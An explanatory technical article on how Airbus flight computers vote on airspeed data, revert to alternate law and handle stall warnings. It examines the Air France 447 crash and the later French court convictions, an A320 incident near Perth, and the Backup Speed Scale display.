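EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2012-0271* (2012) classes this as an unsafe condition, because an autopilot working from two matching false speeds may command an abrupt change of pitch. EASA had first required a flight manual change in 2010 so that crews would apply the right procedure. The 2012 directive orders new software for the MRTT, a military tanker and transport version of the A330-200. Its flight control computers now prevent the crew from engaging the autopilot while airspeed is unreliable. The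 decision therefore rests with these computers, whose reversion latches, rather than with the system that resets itself.

### Two wrong sources against one right one

Airbus warned crews about outvoting in the 2004 bulletin, five years before Air France 447. Its examples were flight through volcanic ash and take-off with mud or insects in two of the tubes. Rule 4 offers little protection in the take-off case, because it looks for a sudden fall in speed and these speeds never rise properly.

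Air France's training notes for 2008–2009, which BEA quotes in its second interim report, describe the same possibility as exceptional. They state that the flight control and guidance computers will both use two incorrect ADRs if they have not rejected them. In the simulator exercise that went with the notes, the aircraft stayed in normal law and no alarm sounded. The pilots of Air France 447 had therefore practised a failure that the computers do not detect, whereas the computers did detect the failure on their flight.

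Pilots are prone to the same error as the voting logic, since anyone who sees two matching speeds and one odd one will tend to distrust the odd one. Airbus told crews in its safety magazine in 2007 not to reject a suspect ADR instinctively. The bulletin is stricter, and allows a crew to switch off the outlier only after positively confirming that the other two are correct. That takes evidence from outside the three airspeeds, such as the pitch and thrust that normally go with a given speed. (The same weakness exists in voting on angle of attack, where two vanes frozen at one angle can outvote a third.)

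### Slow shared drift

The four rules do not detect a drift that affects every probe equally. The sources still agree, so the computers reject none of them, and the voted airspeed changes too slowly to trigger rule 4.

This can happen if ice seals the drain holes as well as the mouth of each tube. In level flight, the trapped pressure gives a steady reading that looks normal even if the aircraft is losing speed. In a climb that starts at 35,000 feet and 272 knots, the reading rises by about 11 knots per 1,000 feet, or about a fifth of a knot per second at a climb rate of 1,000 feet per minute. Even if rule 4 applied to rises as well as falls, this drift would be more than 150 times too slow to trigger it.

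The guidance computers can then make the situation worse. In a climb at fixed thrust, the autopilot holds its target speed by raising or lowering the nose. When trapped pressure makes the speed appear too high, the autopilot raises the nose to reduce it, and Airbus' bulletin lists this pitching up as a symptom. The aircraft then climbs faster for a while, which raises the false reading further while the true speed falls. The crew sees an airspeed close to the target or a little above it, with no warning that the sources disagree.

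A rate limit strict enough to detect this drift would also take the aircraft out of normal law during ordinary manoeuvres. An airliner slowing down for an approach can lose about a knot per second, several times the rate of the drift.

Wan, Keviczky and Verhaegen (2016) point out in *Robust Air Data Sensor Fault Diagnosis With Enhanced Fault Sensitivity* that voting works well against a single fault but is inadequate against simultaneous ones. They compare each airspeed reading with an estimate built largely on inertial measurements. *Implementation of real-time moving horizon estimation for robust air data sensor fault* (2016) applies this approach to eight test scenarios in which two of three sensors fail at the same time, some with a constant offset and others with a runaway reading. The main difficulty is wind, because a change in wind alters the airspeed reading just as a faulty probe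 would. A check loose enough to tolerate gusts may therefore miss a slow drift. Wan and colleagues reduce this problem by limiting how strong the wind used to account for a discrepancy can be and how fast it can change.

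## What changes when normal law gives way to alternate law

In alternate law, an A330 still responds to a pull on the sidestick much as it does in normal law, because the computers still turn the pull into a load factor. In roll, however, the stick may move the control surfaces directly, and the computers no longer stop the pilot from leaving the flight envelope. BEA describes four laws besides normal law. The voting rules lead to alternate 2, and alternate 2B is the version that applies once the computers have rejected all three ADRs.

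| Law | Pitch: the sidestick commands | Roll: the sidestick commands | Protections that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Load factor | Roll rate | Load factor, pitch, bank, high speed, high angle of attack |
| Alternate 1 | Load factor | Roll rate | Load factor and bank; sometimes weaker speed protections |
| Alternate 2 | Load factor | Ailerons and spoilers directly | Load factor; sometimes weaker speed protections |
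| Alternate 2B | Load factor, with some gains fixed | Ailerons and spoilers directly | Load factor |
| Direct | Elevator directly | Ailerons and spoilers directly | None |
| Abnormal attitudes | Load factor, without automatic trim | Ailerons and spoilers directly, with full authority | Load factor |

The weaker speed protections, called high and low speed stability, gently pitch the nose to bring the aircraft back towards a safe speed, and the pilot can override them. The bank limit remains only in alternate 1, according to A330 notes in the pilots' forum thread *AF447 Thread No. 3*. In another thread, *AF447*, PJ2 (2009) quotes an A330 manual that describes pitch control in alternate 1 as similar to normal law, but with limited gains and less feedback from the pitch rate.

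The abnormal attitudes law is for recovering from an upset. It takes over if, for example, the bank angle exceeds 125°, almost twice what normal law permits. The only level below direct law is a mechanical backup. If every flight control computer fails, the elevators centre automatically and the pilots fly with manual pitch trim and the rudder pedals.

The A320 has no equivalent of alternate 1. Its roll control becomes direct as soon as it leaves normal law, and lowering the landing gear in alternate law puts its pitch control into direct law as well.

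### Why some protections go and one stays

High-speed protection is lost because it needs valid airspeed and Mach number. The angle-of-attack limit is also lost, even though ice in a pitot tube doesn't affect the vanes that measure the angle. The maximum safe angle falls as the Mach number rises, and the Mach number depends on data from the pitot probe. Once the computers have rejected all three ADRs, they have no reliable Mach number for setting the limit.

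Load factor comes from accelerometers in the inertial references, which need no probe in the airstream. The computers therefore keep the load-factor command and the load-factor limit, which is 2.5 g with the flaps retracted. The limit protects the structure from a violent pull but does little to prevent a stall at cruising altitude, where roughly 1.3 g is enough to set off the stall warning.

Alternate 2 law removes the pitch and bank limits, even though both angles are inertial data. The bank limit is part of the roll-rate law, so it is lost when the stick begins to control the ailerons directly. Missing air data does not explain the loss of the pitch limit, and Airbus later added a pitch limit to alternate law.

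The remaining functions also have to work without airspeed. In alternate 2B, some pitch gains are fixed at their values for the aircraft's maximum speed, 330 knots with the flaps retracted. At 272 knots the elevator produces only about two thirds of the force it would at 330, so the fixed gains move it too little. The computers can correct most of this because they still measure the resulting load factor. BEA found that the fixed gains hardly change the handling unless the aircraft is abnormally slow. At 150 knots the elevator produces about a fifth of the force it would at 330.

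On Airbus aircraft, the maximum rudder travel normally decreases from 35° to 4° as speed increases. If invalid airspeed data causes the reversion, the limit freezes at its current value. A limit frozen in cruise is small, which is safe for the structure at high speed but leaves less rudder for a slow approach.

The load-factor command can also raise the nose as the aircraft slows, which matters more once the protections are lost. If thrust is slightly too low to hold speed and the pilot leaves the sidestick alone, lift starts to fall as the aircraft slows. The accelerometers register less than 1 g, and the computers raise the nose until the load factor is back to 1 g. This repeats as the speed decays, with the angle of attack rising each time. The angle-of-attack limit stops this process in normal law but is absent in alternate 2B, where BEA states that the A330 would eventually stall without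 any input from the pilot.

On a conventional aircraft, a pilot holding altitude has to pull harder on the stick as speed drops, and the increasing force warns of low speed. Certification authorities accepted the absence of this cue on the A330 because the envelope protections made it unnecessary. That reasoning doesn't apply in alternate 2B, which removes the protections but does not restore the cue.

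In alternate 2 law, the computers no longer hold the wings level when the pilot lets go of the stick, and the ailerons have no trim. The pilot must correct every roll disturbance by hand while leaving pitch mostly alone, using the same stick for both.

### How long alternate law lasts

Alternate law stays active for the rest of the flight if the voted airspeed falls suddenly and, ten seconds later, is still at least 50 knots below its value before the fall. It also stays active for the rest of the flight if the last two sources disagree and the computers reject both.

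A blockage by ice crystals usually lasts one or two minutes, so the ten-second check tends to happen during it. This probably explains why 12 of the 13 aircraft BEA studied stayed in alternate law until the end of the flight, although the longest continuous loss of valid airspeed was 3 minutes and 20 seconds. On the Jetstar A330 near Guam, the captain's airspeed was wrong for about five seconds, but the aircraft flew in alternate law for about four hours and forty minutes, based on ATSB's landing time of 20:17.

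For nearly all of that time the crew had good airspeed data and no angle-of-attack limit. The argument for latching is that airspeed readings can agree and still be wrong. The drawback is that the crew must rely on the stall warning instead of the limit for a long flight.

### The stall warning

The stall warning is a synthetic voice calling "STALL, STALL", followed by a cricket sound and a red Master Warning light. The pilot must make the recovery. On the A330, the warning threshold falls as Mach number rises, so in alternate or direct law the warning comes before buffet. BEA notes that on some other types, such as the A320, the threshold is often independent of Mach number and chosen for low altitudes. A false Mach number therefore affects the A320's warning less, but the threshold is also less well matched to the wing at cruising altitude.

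BEA puts the margin to the stall warning in cruise at about 1.5° of angle of attack, or 40 knots. Slowing from 272 to 247 knots uses up one degree and requires a lift coefficient about 21 percent higher, so 1.5° corresponds to roughly 30 percent more lift. A pull of about 1.3 g at constant speed would therefore use up the margin. So would a sudden 12-knot updraught, which tilts the oncoming air by 1.5° at a true airspeed of 461 knots.

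Storm clouds easily contain gusts of this size. BEA counted nine cases of stall warning in its 13 events. All nine occurred in turbulence, and only one followed a distinct movement of the controls. BEA also compared crews' accounts of 17 similar flights. The crews had noticed the warning, but many thought it was inconsistent with the situation.

BEA accepts that these brief warnings did not call for an immediate and forceful response as long as speed, pitch and thrust stayed steady. It also thinks they make an alarm that pilots almost never hear less credible. In one overreaction, in November 2003, the pilots of a TAM A330 with at least two iced probes pulled up hard enough to set off the warning several times, and responded with strong nose-down inputs. Over four minutes, the load factor swung between 1.96 g and −0.26 g, while the altitude varied by less than 600 feet.

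The computer that generates the warning compares the highest valid angle of attack with a threshold based on the highest valid Mach number. Both choices make the warning more likely to sound. If one pitot probe still works, its Mach number is the highest of the three and the threshold is correct.

If all three probes ice up, the threshold is wrong in the dangerous direction. BEA concluded that this had probably happened on Air France 447 within 15 seconds of the reversion. The threshold jumped to about 10°, and the warning stopped when it should have continued. In later test flights, Airbus pilots judged the buffet strong enough to deter them from pulling further at about the same angle. With three iced probes, then, the alarm may come no earlier than severe shaking. (It also stops altogether if all three measured airspeeds fall below 60 knots.)

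### What the crew sees and hears

The autopilot disconnects with a loud "cavalry charge" sound. If the autothrust also disconnects, the thrust stays where it was, and a chime sounds every five seconds until a pilot moves the thrust levers. Amber crosses on the main display mark the lost protections. The ECAM, a central screen, lists the faults and the actions they require.

BEA found these messages a poor guide to the cause. The reversion on Air France 447 came from a check designed specifically to detect blocked pitot probes, yet the screen listed only the consequences, with no message about the probes or the airspeed. The message reads "PROT LOST" in every version of alternate law, even though the load-factor limit remains. Only a small red "SPD LIM" flag beside the speed scale distinguishes 2B. A red and black strip on that scale normally marks the speed at which the stall warning will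 sound, but it disappears when the flight control computers reject the ADRs.

The ECAM displayed a maximum speed, 330 knots or Mach 0.82, but no minimum. The BEA thought this could lead a crew to fear flying too fast and to raise the nose. That bias is wrong for this aircraft because the margin to the stall warning in cruise is small. A modern airliner is very unlikely to exceed the speeds that test crews have shown to be safe, because drag rises so steeply at high speed.

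One message, "NAV ADR DISAGREE", does point towards the air data. It appears on the A330 when one source has differed from the other two for ten seconds and the remaining two then differ from each other. The crew responds by comparing the three airspeeds. On the Jetstar flight the airspeeds already agreed again, so the procedure required nothing more. Agreement at that point shows only that the fault has passed, and it can mislead the crew. Two of BEA's 13 crews decided that their angle-of-attack readings were inconsistent, when the problem was with the airspeed.

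### A real stall warning that a crew ignored

A crew near Perth made the same mistake on 12 September 2015, with more serious consequences. The ATSB's *Unreliable airspeed indication and stall warning involving an Airbus A320* describes a Virgin Australia Regional Airlines flight climbing through about 8,500 feet when the autopilot and autothrust disconnected and several alerts appeared. The crew climbed to 20,000 feet and levelled off to work through the alerts.

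The alerts included engine faults, because engine control also uses air data. The ECAM ranked these above the air data disagreement, which was probably off the bottom of the screen, according to FlightGlobal's *Digital alerts under scrutiny after A320 incident*. The crew dealt with the disagreement only after clearing the engine messages. Australian Aviation's *Airbus updates A320 flight warning system after 2015 Virgin A320 incident* (2019) reports that about eight minutes had passed by then and all three airspeed indicators showed 250 knots.

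On the A320, the same alert can indicate a disagreement in either airspeed or angle of attack. Since the airspeeds matched, the crew concluded that the angle of attack was at fault. The procedure for that case included the line "RISK OF UNDUE STALL WARN". During the approach, a stall warning sounded for six seconds, and the crew took it for a false alarm. The ATSB found that the angle-of-attack readings were correct and the warning was real. Because the aircraft was in alternate law, the flight controls were not limiting the angle of attack while the pilots disregarded the warning.

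The investigators identified two safety issues. ATSB (2019) objected to the ranking, because unreliable airspeed had more immediate safety implications than the engine faults displayed above it. In a separate notice, ATSB (2019) criticised the ambiguous alert and a procedure that could lead to the wrong diagnosis after a short disagreement. Airbus replied in January 2019 with three changes:

- The air data alert will rank above the engine alerts, so that it is visible immediately.
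- The line about undue stall warnings will disappear, because Airbus decided that it covered only theoretical failures.
- A new function will display a red "NAV ALL SPD UNCERTAIN" warning and direct the crew to the unreliable airspeed procedure.

Raising the alert's priority shortens the delay, but a disagreement that lasts only five seconds, as on the Jetstar captain's display, will still end before anyone has read the procedure. Deleting the line about stall warnings is probably more valuable, because a crew that still blames the wrong sensor will no longer have a written reason to ignore the alarm. Nat Nagy, the ATSB's executive director for transport safety, similarly advised pilots in the agency's *Unreliable airspeed indication and stall warning* to respond to a stall warning unless it is absolutely clear that it is wrong.

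Only the new red warning removes the ambiguity, because it identifies airspeed as the problem. Airbus planned to install it on new A320-family aircraft from 2019 and to offer it for older aircraft with suitable computers.

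## Air France 447: a reversion the crew did not recover from

The crew near Perth dismissed a stall warning that lasted six seconds. On Air France 447, the warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds while the nose stayed well above the horizon.

### The sequence

At 2:02 UTC the captain went to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. The aircraft was at 35,000 feet and about to cross a belt of tropical storms. The pilot flying, in the right-hand seat, had 807 hours on the type. The other copilot had 4,479, but the captain had implicitly made the less experienced man his relief. At 2:08 they turned 12° to the left, probably to avoid weather on the radar, and then slowed slightly to Mach 0.8. Two minutes later ice crystals began to block the probes.

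The times below come from the final report and its annex, *FDR Chronology*, which sets out the recorded flight data.

| Time | Altitude (ft) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | 35,024 | The autopilot disconnects and the aircraft rolls 8° to the right |
| 2:10:06 | | The flight controls change to alternate 2B |
| 2:10:07–18 | | The pilot flying pulls the stick back, at times to three quarters of its travel; the nose rises to 11° |
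| 2:10:10 | | The stall warning sounds for about a second, and again at 2:10:13 |
| 2:10:26 | about 36,000 | The climb rate peaks at 6,900 ft/min |
| 2:10:51 | 37,500 | The continuous stall warning begins, at an angle of attack of 6° |
| 2:10:56 | | The thrust levers go to full power; the pilot flying is still pulling |
| 2:11:10 | 37,924 | The aircraft reaches its highest point |
| 2:11:42 | | The captain returns |
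| 2:11:45 | 35,372 | The stall warning stops |
| 2:11:58 | | The aircraft is falling at 15,300 ft/min |
| 2:14:28 | 0 | The aircraft hits the sea |

A gust caused the first roll. The pilot flying corrected it with stick movements that went almost from stop to stop, because in alternate 2B the stick moves the ailerons directly and he was not used to this at high altitude. He also pulled back on the stick. One of several explanations BEA offers is that a false Mach number, caused by faulty pitot readings, had upset the altitude correction, so his display showed a sudden loss of about 300 feet. He may have been trying to regain this height, which the aircraft had not actually lost.

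That explains why he first pulled back better than why he kept pulling. The BEA could not determine why he continued. It suggests that the roll or the fault messages absorbed his attention, or that, under stress, he made a climb he had been wanting to make for some time.

Investigators simulated the aircraft's flight up to 2:10:54 and found that, without stick inputs, it would have rolled slowly to the left with only small changes in pitch and altitude, so the weather did not cause the climb. The climb accounts for most of the lost speed. Slowing from Mach 0.80 to Mach 0.68 releases enough energy to lift an aircraft by about 3,000 feet, and this one had gained 2,500 feet.

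By 2:10:49 the pilot flying had pushed the sidestick forward several times, at the other copilot's urging. The pitch had dropped to less than 6° nose-up and the climb had slowed to 1,100 feet per minute. Two seconds later the continuous stall warning began, and he pulled back again. Within six seconds the angle of attack had risen from 6° to 10°.

Alternate law then made the stall harder to recover from. The stick still commanded load factor, and the automatic trim still worked. As the pilot flying held the stick back, the computers moved the horizontal stabiliser, the large surface at the tail, from 3° to 13° nose-up in about a minute. It stayed near 13° until impact. The abnormal attitudes law would have stopped the trim, but it never activated. The computers had rejected all three ADRs, so only inertial measurements such as an extreme bank angle could activate it, and the aircraft never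 met those conditions.

### Which speeds were wrong, and for how long

The left-hand display was wrong for 29 seconds, until 2:10:36. The standby instrument dipped briefly at 2:10:08, read correctly for about four seconds, and was then wrong for about 55 seconds, until 2:11:07.

The recorder did not store what the right-hand display, in front of the pilot flying, showed. Based on BEA's reconstruction, the display may have been wrong for about a minute, and an attempt to fix it prolonged the error. Between 2:10:39 and 2:10:46, a pilot switched it from ADR 2 to ADR 3. The probe for ADR 2 had cleared by 2:10:46 at the latest, but the probe for ADR 3 stayed blocked for another 20 seconds.

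When the continuous stall warning began, the left-hand display showed a correct speed of about 215 knots. The standby instrument incorrectly showed about 120 knots, and the right-hand display probably showed the same wrong speed, since ADR 3 uses the same probe as the standby instrument.

Recovering probes could also have misled the crew. An arrow on the speed scale shows the predicted speed ten seconds ahead. When a probe clears, its reading jumps, and the calculation treats the jump as acceleration. BEA found that around the start of the stall warning the arrow could have pointed to a significant gain in speed, although the aircraft was slowing down.

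### A warning that stopped in the stall

The stall warning stopped just after the angle of attack had reached 41.5°, because all three measured airspeeds had fallen below 60 knots. The A330 ignores its angle-of-attack vanes in that condition, mainly to prevent false alarms.

The aircraft was moving much faster than 60 knots. Its last recorded ground speed was 107 knots, and it was descending at 10,912 feet per minute, or 108 knots. Ignoring wind, that combines to about 150 knots through the air. The pitot tubes registered little of the air's pressure because they point forward and the air was arriving steeply from below. FlightGlobal reported that the BEA described such angles of attack as "never encountered in flight tests, or even considered".

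The rule also reversed the warning's usual meaning. Lowering the nose could raise the measured speed above 60 knots, which made the angle of attack valid and set off the warning, while raising the nose could stop it. At 2:12:33 the pilot flying pushed the stick fully forward for two seconds. The warning sounded a second later and again at 2:12:40, as the nose came down and the measured speed rose past 150 knots. From 2:12:52 he pulled the stick back. The measured speed fell to 56 knots, and the angle-of-attack readings soon became invalid again.

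An unnamed Airbus source told FlightGlobal that this had not confused the crew. The source counted eight further warnings in the 75 seconds after the first one stopped. Four came while the pilot flying held the stick fully back, with no sign that he relaxed it. Two came with inputs apparently unrelated to the alarm, and only two fitted the theory that the alarm was guiding him. Airbus had an interest in this reading, but the flight data support part of it. The stick was at its rear stop from 2:11:41 to 2:12:15, and four of the warnings fall in that period. BEA counts ten warnings because it includes two more before impact, and it also links only two to his nose-up inputs.

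The stall warning had already sounded for 54 seconds when it cut off, so the cut-off cannot explain how the aircraft came to stall, but it may have made recovery less likely. The captain had returned to the cockpit only about three seconds before the warning stopped, so he heard almost none of the continuous alarm.

### Steering bars that came and went

The flight director's bars vanished and returned as the ADRs disagreed and agreed again. The pilots never switched them off, although the unreliable airspeed procedure requires it. Apart from a few very short reappearances, BEA found that the bars were visible in three periods before the angle of attack became invalid:

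| Bars visible | What they guided the pilot to do | What the aircraft was doing |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:17–21 | Capture the cruising altitude | Climbing at more than 5,000 ft/min |
| 2:10:26–36 | Climb at 6,000 ft/min | Climbing at up to 6,900 ft/min |
| 2:10:47–2:11:40 | Climb at 1,400 ft/min | Climbing slowly, then stalling and falling |

In the second and third periods, the target was close to the aircraft's climb rate when the bars returned. The second-period target made an excessive climb look intended. The third-period target was worse, because a pilot who followed it would have kept raising the nose while the aircraft was sinking.

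It is uncertain how much the flight director bars influenced the pilot flying. He pushed forward at 2:10:27, and the climb rate soon fell below the 6,000 feet per minute that the bars represented, so he was not simply following them at that point. His inputs during the stall were mostly nose-up, which is consistent with following the bars but also with the rest of his behavior.

### Seventeen other crews

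The BEA's human factors group examined whether another crew would have done the same in that situation, using accounts from the seventeen similar flights whose crews had often doubted the stall warning. Few had called for the unreliable airspeed procedure. Some had found it hard to choose a procedure with so many warnings on the screen. Others had taken the unreliable airspeed procedure's title literally. Air France called it "IAS douteuse", or doubtful airspeed, so crews who were certain their airspeed was wrong did not think it applied.

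The airline's rules gave crews another reason to skip the procedure. The first part, which crews memorised, applied only if the fault "dangerously affected" the flight, which pilots generally associated with the risk of hitting terrain. A crew that skipped this part went to a longer checklist, where they would find no reminder to switch off the autopilot, autothrust and flight directors.

The thirteen events with recorded data, two of which are also among the seventeen, show the same gap. BEA found no sign that any of these crews had carried out the memorised actions. None tried to set the recommended 5° of pitch. In five cases the thrust stayed locked for more than a minute. Yet altitude varied by only about 1,000 feet, except in five deliberate descents after a stall warning, and every crew regained its autopilot.

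Neglecting the procedure was therefore normal, and what distinguishes Air France 447 is the sustained climb. The comparison is biased because all these crews survived to give their accounts, and it is little help in estimating how often a startled pilot might pull too hard, as the TAM crew did in 2003 and survived. But it considerably weakens the argument that blocked probes were an acceptable failure because crews had a procedure and training for it.

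### What BEA concluded

BEA attributes the accident to a succession of events. The probes iced up and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot flying destabilised the flight path, the crew did not connect the loss of airspeed indications with the procedure for it, and the other copilot noticed the climb late and did too little to correct it. The crew then did not recognise that the aircraft was approaching a stall, or later that it had stalled.

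BEA connects much of what the pilots did wrong to design and training. The flight was the first time these copilots had to hand-fly an A330 at high altitude with unfamiliar control laws and no warning, and BEA considers the lack of practice a reason for the excessive inputs. Each pilot's stick is hard for the other to see, and at night and in cloud, the other copilot could judge how hard his colleague was pulling only from his instruments. Air France had told its crews about earlier incidents, but not in a way that made them think of blocked probes as a risk when crossing storms.

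BEA made 41 safety recommendations over the investigation, covering training, simulators, cockpit design, certification, flight recorders, the relief of captains, how airlines and authorities learn from incidents, and search and rescue. Werfelman (2012) reports in *Expect the Unexpected* that the final set centred on training crews to recognise and handle unexpected developments. BEA also asked for work on how the stall warning behaves at extreme angles of attack. FlightGlobal reports that investigators were also considering a visual alarm to accompany the spoken one. This is consistent with research cited by BEA, which found that people under heavy workload tend to favour what they see over what they hear when the two seem to conflict.

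Air France added unreliable airspeed at high altitude in alternate law to its simulator training, and revised its rules on who takes command while the captain rests.

### What the courts concluded

The criminal case went back and forth for years. In its summary of the proceedings, Cour d'appel de Paris (2026) gives the main dates:

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| 29 August 2019 | Investigating judges dismiss the case |
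| 12 May 2021 | The appeal court sends Airbus and Air France to trial |
| 17 April 2023 | The trial court acquits both |
| 27 April 2023 | Prosecutors appeal |
| 21 May 2026 | The appeal court convicts both of involuntary manslaughter |

The two courts differed chiefly over causation. In 2023, the trial court found errors of "imprudence" but "no indisputable link of causality" with the deaths, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). The appeal court held the companies "solely and entirely responsible", according to The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026), and fined each the maximum of €225,000.

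*Les fautes retenues* (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026) lists four faults by Airbus. The central screen did not identify the cause of the failure. Airbus had not introduced a stall recovery procedure before the accident. It had classed the loss of airspeed as "major", although a rating of "hazardous" would have let the European regulator order corrective action. It was also slow to inform airlines. Air France had not trained its crews adequately for this failure and had made poor use of reports from its pilots in 2008 and 2009.

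These arguments are not equally strong. BEA also criticised the screen, and a clear message might have directed the crew to the right procedure. But it would not have told them much sooner that the airspeed had failed, because one copilot said "we've lost the speeds" at 2:10:16, 11 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. By then the nose was already at about 11°. The argument about stall recovery relies on experts who thought the aircraft could still recover at 35,000 feet, roughly where the warning stopped. A procedure would have helped only if someone had recognised the stall, and nobody did. The classification had wider consequences, because it affected what every airline and regulator did before the flight.

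FlightGlobal reported that Air France had warned its pilots seven months before the accident about six incidents with lost airspeed, a change to alternate law and possible stall warnings, and had advised small corrections. The court found the airline's response ineffective. The flight partly supports that finding, since neither copilot recognised the pattern in time.

The court's list is narrower than the phrase "solely and entirely responsible", which sounds like a denial that the pilots made mistakes. The court describes each company's negligence as an indirect but certain contribution, and rejects the defence that pilot error had broken the chain of causes. BEA's account is compatible with most of this, because its investigation was not meant to apportion blame and a crew can mishandle a failure that others had left it badly prepared for.

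Air France and Airbus have denied criminal liability and blamed pilot error, according to Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter*. Airbus objects in *AF447 Flight* (2026) that the judgment contradicts the 2019 dismissal, the 2023 acquittal and the prosecutors' earlier submissions. The prosecutors later changed their position and asked for convictions at the second trial. The French pilots' union SNPL welcomed the outcome in *Crash du vol AF447* (2026).

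Airbus and Air France said on the day of the judgment that they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases, which reviews points of law. A lawyer for the families quoted in Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) thought another full trial was possible if that court faulted the ruling. Lawyers also warned that the appeals could take years.

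### Would normal law have helped?

Normal law would have prevented the stall, even with the stick fully back. If thrust is too low for level flight at the angle-of-attack limit, the aircraft descends without stalling. The other protections would have made little difference, because pitch peaked at about 18°, bank at 41° and load factor at 1.6 g, all well inside the limits of normal law.

It is less clear whether normal law could have run. Its angle-of-attack limit needs two inputs, the angle of attack and the Mach number. The angle was available, because the vanes for ADR 2 and ADR 3 agreed closely throughout the climb. The third vane responded slowly and stayed at 2.1° while the others rose to 6°, but comparing the three would have revealed the error. The Mach number was the problem, because the probes for ADR 1 and ADR 3 were both blocked for about 20 seconds, from 2:10:14 to 2:10:34, and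 the state of the ADR 2 probe is uncertain.

The computers could have kept using the last valid Mach number, about 0.8. With the usual cruise margin of 1.5°, an angle-of-attack limit near the stall warning threshold would have been about 4.5°. That limit would have resisted the first pull, which raised the angle of attack to about 5°. As the aircraft slowed, the limit would have become too strict, because the true warning threshold at Mach 0.68 was 6°. The aircraft would then have descended earlier than necessary, which is tolerable at 37,000 feet but dangerous near the ground.

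Mach number can also be estimated without pitot pressure. The BEA did this after the accident from ground speed, wind and outside temperature, and its estimates matched the recorded values well. An onboard computer would have had to use wind and temperature values from before the blockage, because a false Mach number corrupts both.

Another possibility was to bring normal law back sooner. ADR 1 was correct again by 2:10:36 and ADR 2 by 2:10:46 at the latest, about five seconds before the continuous stall warning. The steering bars returned at 2:10:47 for this reason. If the flight control computers had used the same rule, the angle-of-attack limit could have been working again before the aircraft stalled. But the bars had also returned at 2:10:17, when the two recorded speeds were 80 and 92 knots and the true speed was well over 200. The same rule would have brought normal law back then with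 a false airspeed, a limit set far too high and elevator commands scaled for a much slower aircraft.

The angle-of-attack readings were not fully independent of the pitot tubes. The left-hand airspeed reading fell to 52 knots while the aircraft was still flying normally. If the other two had also fallen below 60 knots at that moment, the computers would have discarded every angle-of-attack reading, including the correct ones.

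## The Backup Speed Scale: angle-of-attack bands in place of airspeed

Two of the three angle-of-attack vanes on Air France 447 closely tracked its approach to the stall while the airspeeds were wrong, but no instrument showed the pilots the angle. Airbus already sold a display, the Backup Speed Scale (BUSS), that would have shown it in simplified form. According to ATSB's *Airspeed indication failure on take-off involving Airbus A330, 9M-MTK* (2022), the BUSS became an option on the A330 and A340 in 2006 and on the A320 family in 2007. It is standard on the A380. A press report put the price at about €300,000 per aircraft in 2010.

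Airbus vice-president Jean-Michel Roy, quoted by Kingsley-Jones in *Flight International*, said Airbus launched the new display because contamination had caused false airspeeds on A330s and A340s, and the aircraft's systems could not isolate the faulty source. He summed up the display's logic as "fly the green".

### Coloured bands instead of a number

Weight and load factor change the speed at which a wing stalls, but not the angle of attack at which it stalls. At a given flap setting and low Mach number, an angle-of-attack display can therefore mark where the stall begins without using speed, weight or load factor.

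The BUSS replaces the airspeed scale on both pilots' main displays. A pointer moves along a strip with green in the middle, amber on either side and red at the ends. Red at one end means the aircraft is too slow and its angle of attack is large, and red at the other means it is too fast. The pilot keeps the pointer in the green by adjusting pitch and thrust, and on approach aims for a marker on the scale.

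The fast end is less exact than the slow end, because the upper limit protects the structure and is a speed rather than an angle. Rearranging the lift equation gives:

V = √(2nW/(ρS·CL))

At a fixed angle of attack, speed in level flight rises with the square root of weight. With the pointer in the same place, an A330 weighing 211.5 tonnes flies about 6 percent faster than one weighing 187 tonnes. If the fast end of the green band marks a fixed angle, Airbus must have chosen it for some assumed weight, and a heavier aircraft could exceed its speed limit with the pointer still in the green.

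Flaps and slats change the relation between angle of attack and lift, so each setting needs its own limits. Speed brakes, panels that rise from the top of the wing, also change it, but the scale does not account for them, so crews must not use them while the BUSS is on.

Switching off the ADRs removes static pressure data as well as airspeed, so the main displays show GPS altitude instead, along with radio altimeter height near the ground. GPS measures geometric height, while controllers and other aircraft use pressure altitude. If the air is 10 °C warmer than the standard atmosphere, the two differ by roughly 350 feet at 10,000 feet.

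### The tables it replaced

Without the BUSS, a crew that has lost all airspeed indications flies by tables of pitch and thrust. In steady flight, a given pitch and thrust produce a predictable speed for the aircraft's weight, altitude and flap setting. Barthe, in *Unreliable Speed*, describes separate tables for climb, cruise, descent and approach. One pilot has to keep looking up new values as the flight progresses, and nothing on the display confirms that the aircraft has reached the expected speed. The BUSS provides that confirmation with a pointer that moves towards the slow end of the scale as the aircraft slows.

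Crews flying by the tables also had to leave one ADR on, even if they did not trust its airspeed, because the vane readings reached the stall warning through the ADRs. For the BUSS, Airbus rerouted the angle of attack through the inertial references, so a crew can switch off all three ADRs and still have a stall warning. The rule that discards the vane readings below 60 knots, which silenced the warning on Air France 447, presumably no longer applies either, because no measured airspeed is in use.

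### Switching off all three ADRs

The BUSS appears only when all three ADRs are off, which is the last step of the unreliable airspeed procedure:

1. If the flight is not safely under control, disconnect the autopilot, autothrust and flight directors and set the memorised pitch and thrust. These are 15° with full thrust just after take-off, 10° with climb thrust up to 10,000 feet, and 5° with climb thrust above that.
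2. Level off at a safe height and compare the airspeeds.
3. If the comparison identifies the faulty ADR, switch it off and fly with the others.
4. If all three are wrong, or the crew cannot tell which are, switch off all three and fly the green band. This step applies only below flight level 250, which is about 25,000 feet.

On some aircraft, the monitoring functions that come with the BUSS detect the failure and display an instruction to switch off the ADRs. Otherwise, the crew has to recognize the failure and decide to switch them off without that prompt.

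The fourth step has costs, which the emergency procedure in FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2018) lists for the A320 family:

| Function | With all three ADRs off |
|---|---|
| Flight controls | Alternate law; on some aircraft, direct law when the flaps are up |
| Autopilot, autothrust, flight directors | Off |
| Cabin pressure | No automatic control |
| Rudder travel limiter | Inoperative |
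| Landing gear | Lowers by gravity only |

On the original version, the crew could not switch the three ADRs back on in flight after switching them off. The ADRs keep running, and the switches only stop other systems from using their data, but Airbus provided no procedure for restoring them before landing. A crew that switches them off too early may therefore lose three airspeeds that would have recovered two minutes later.

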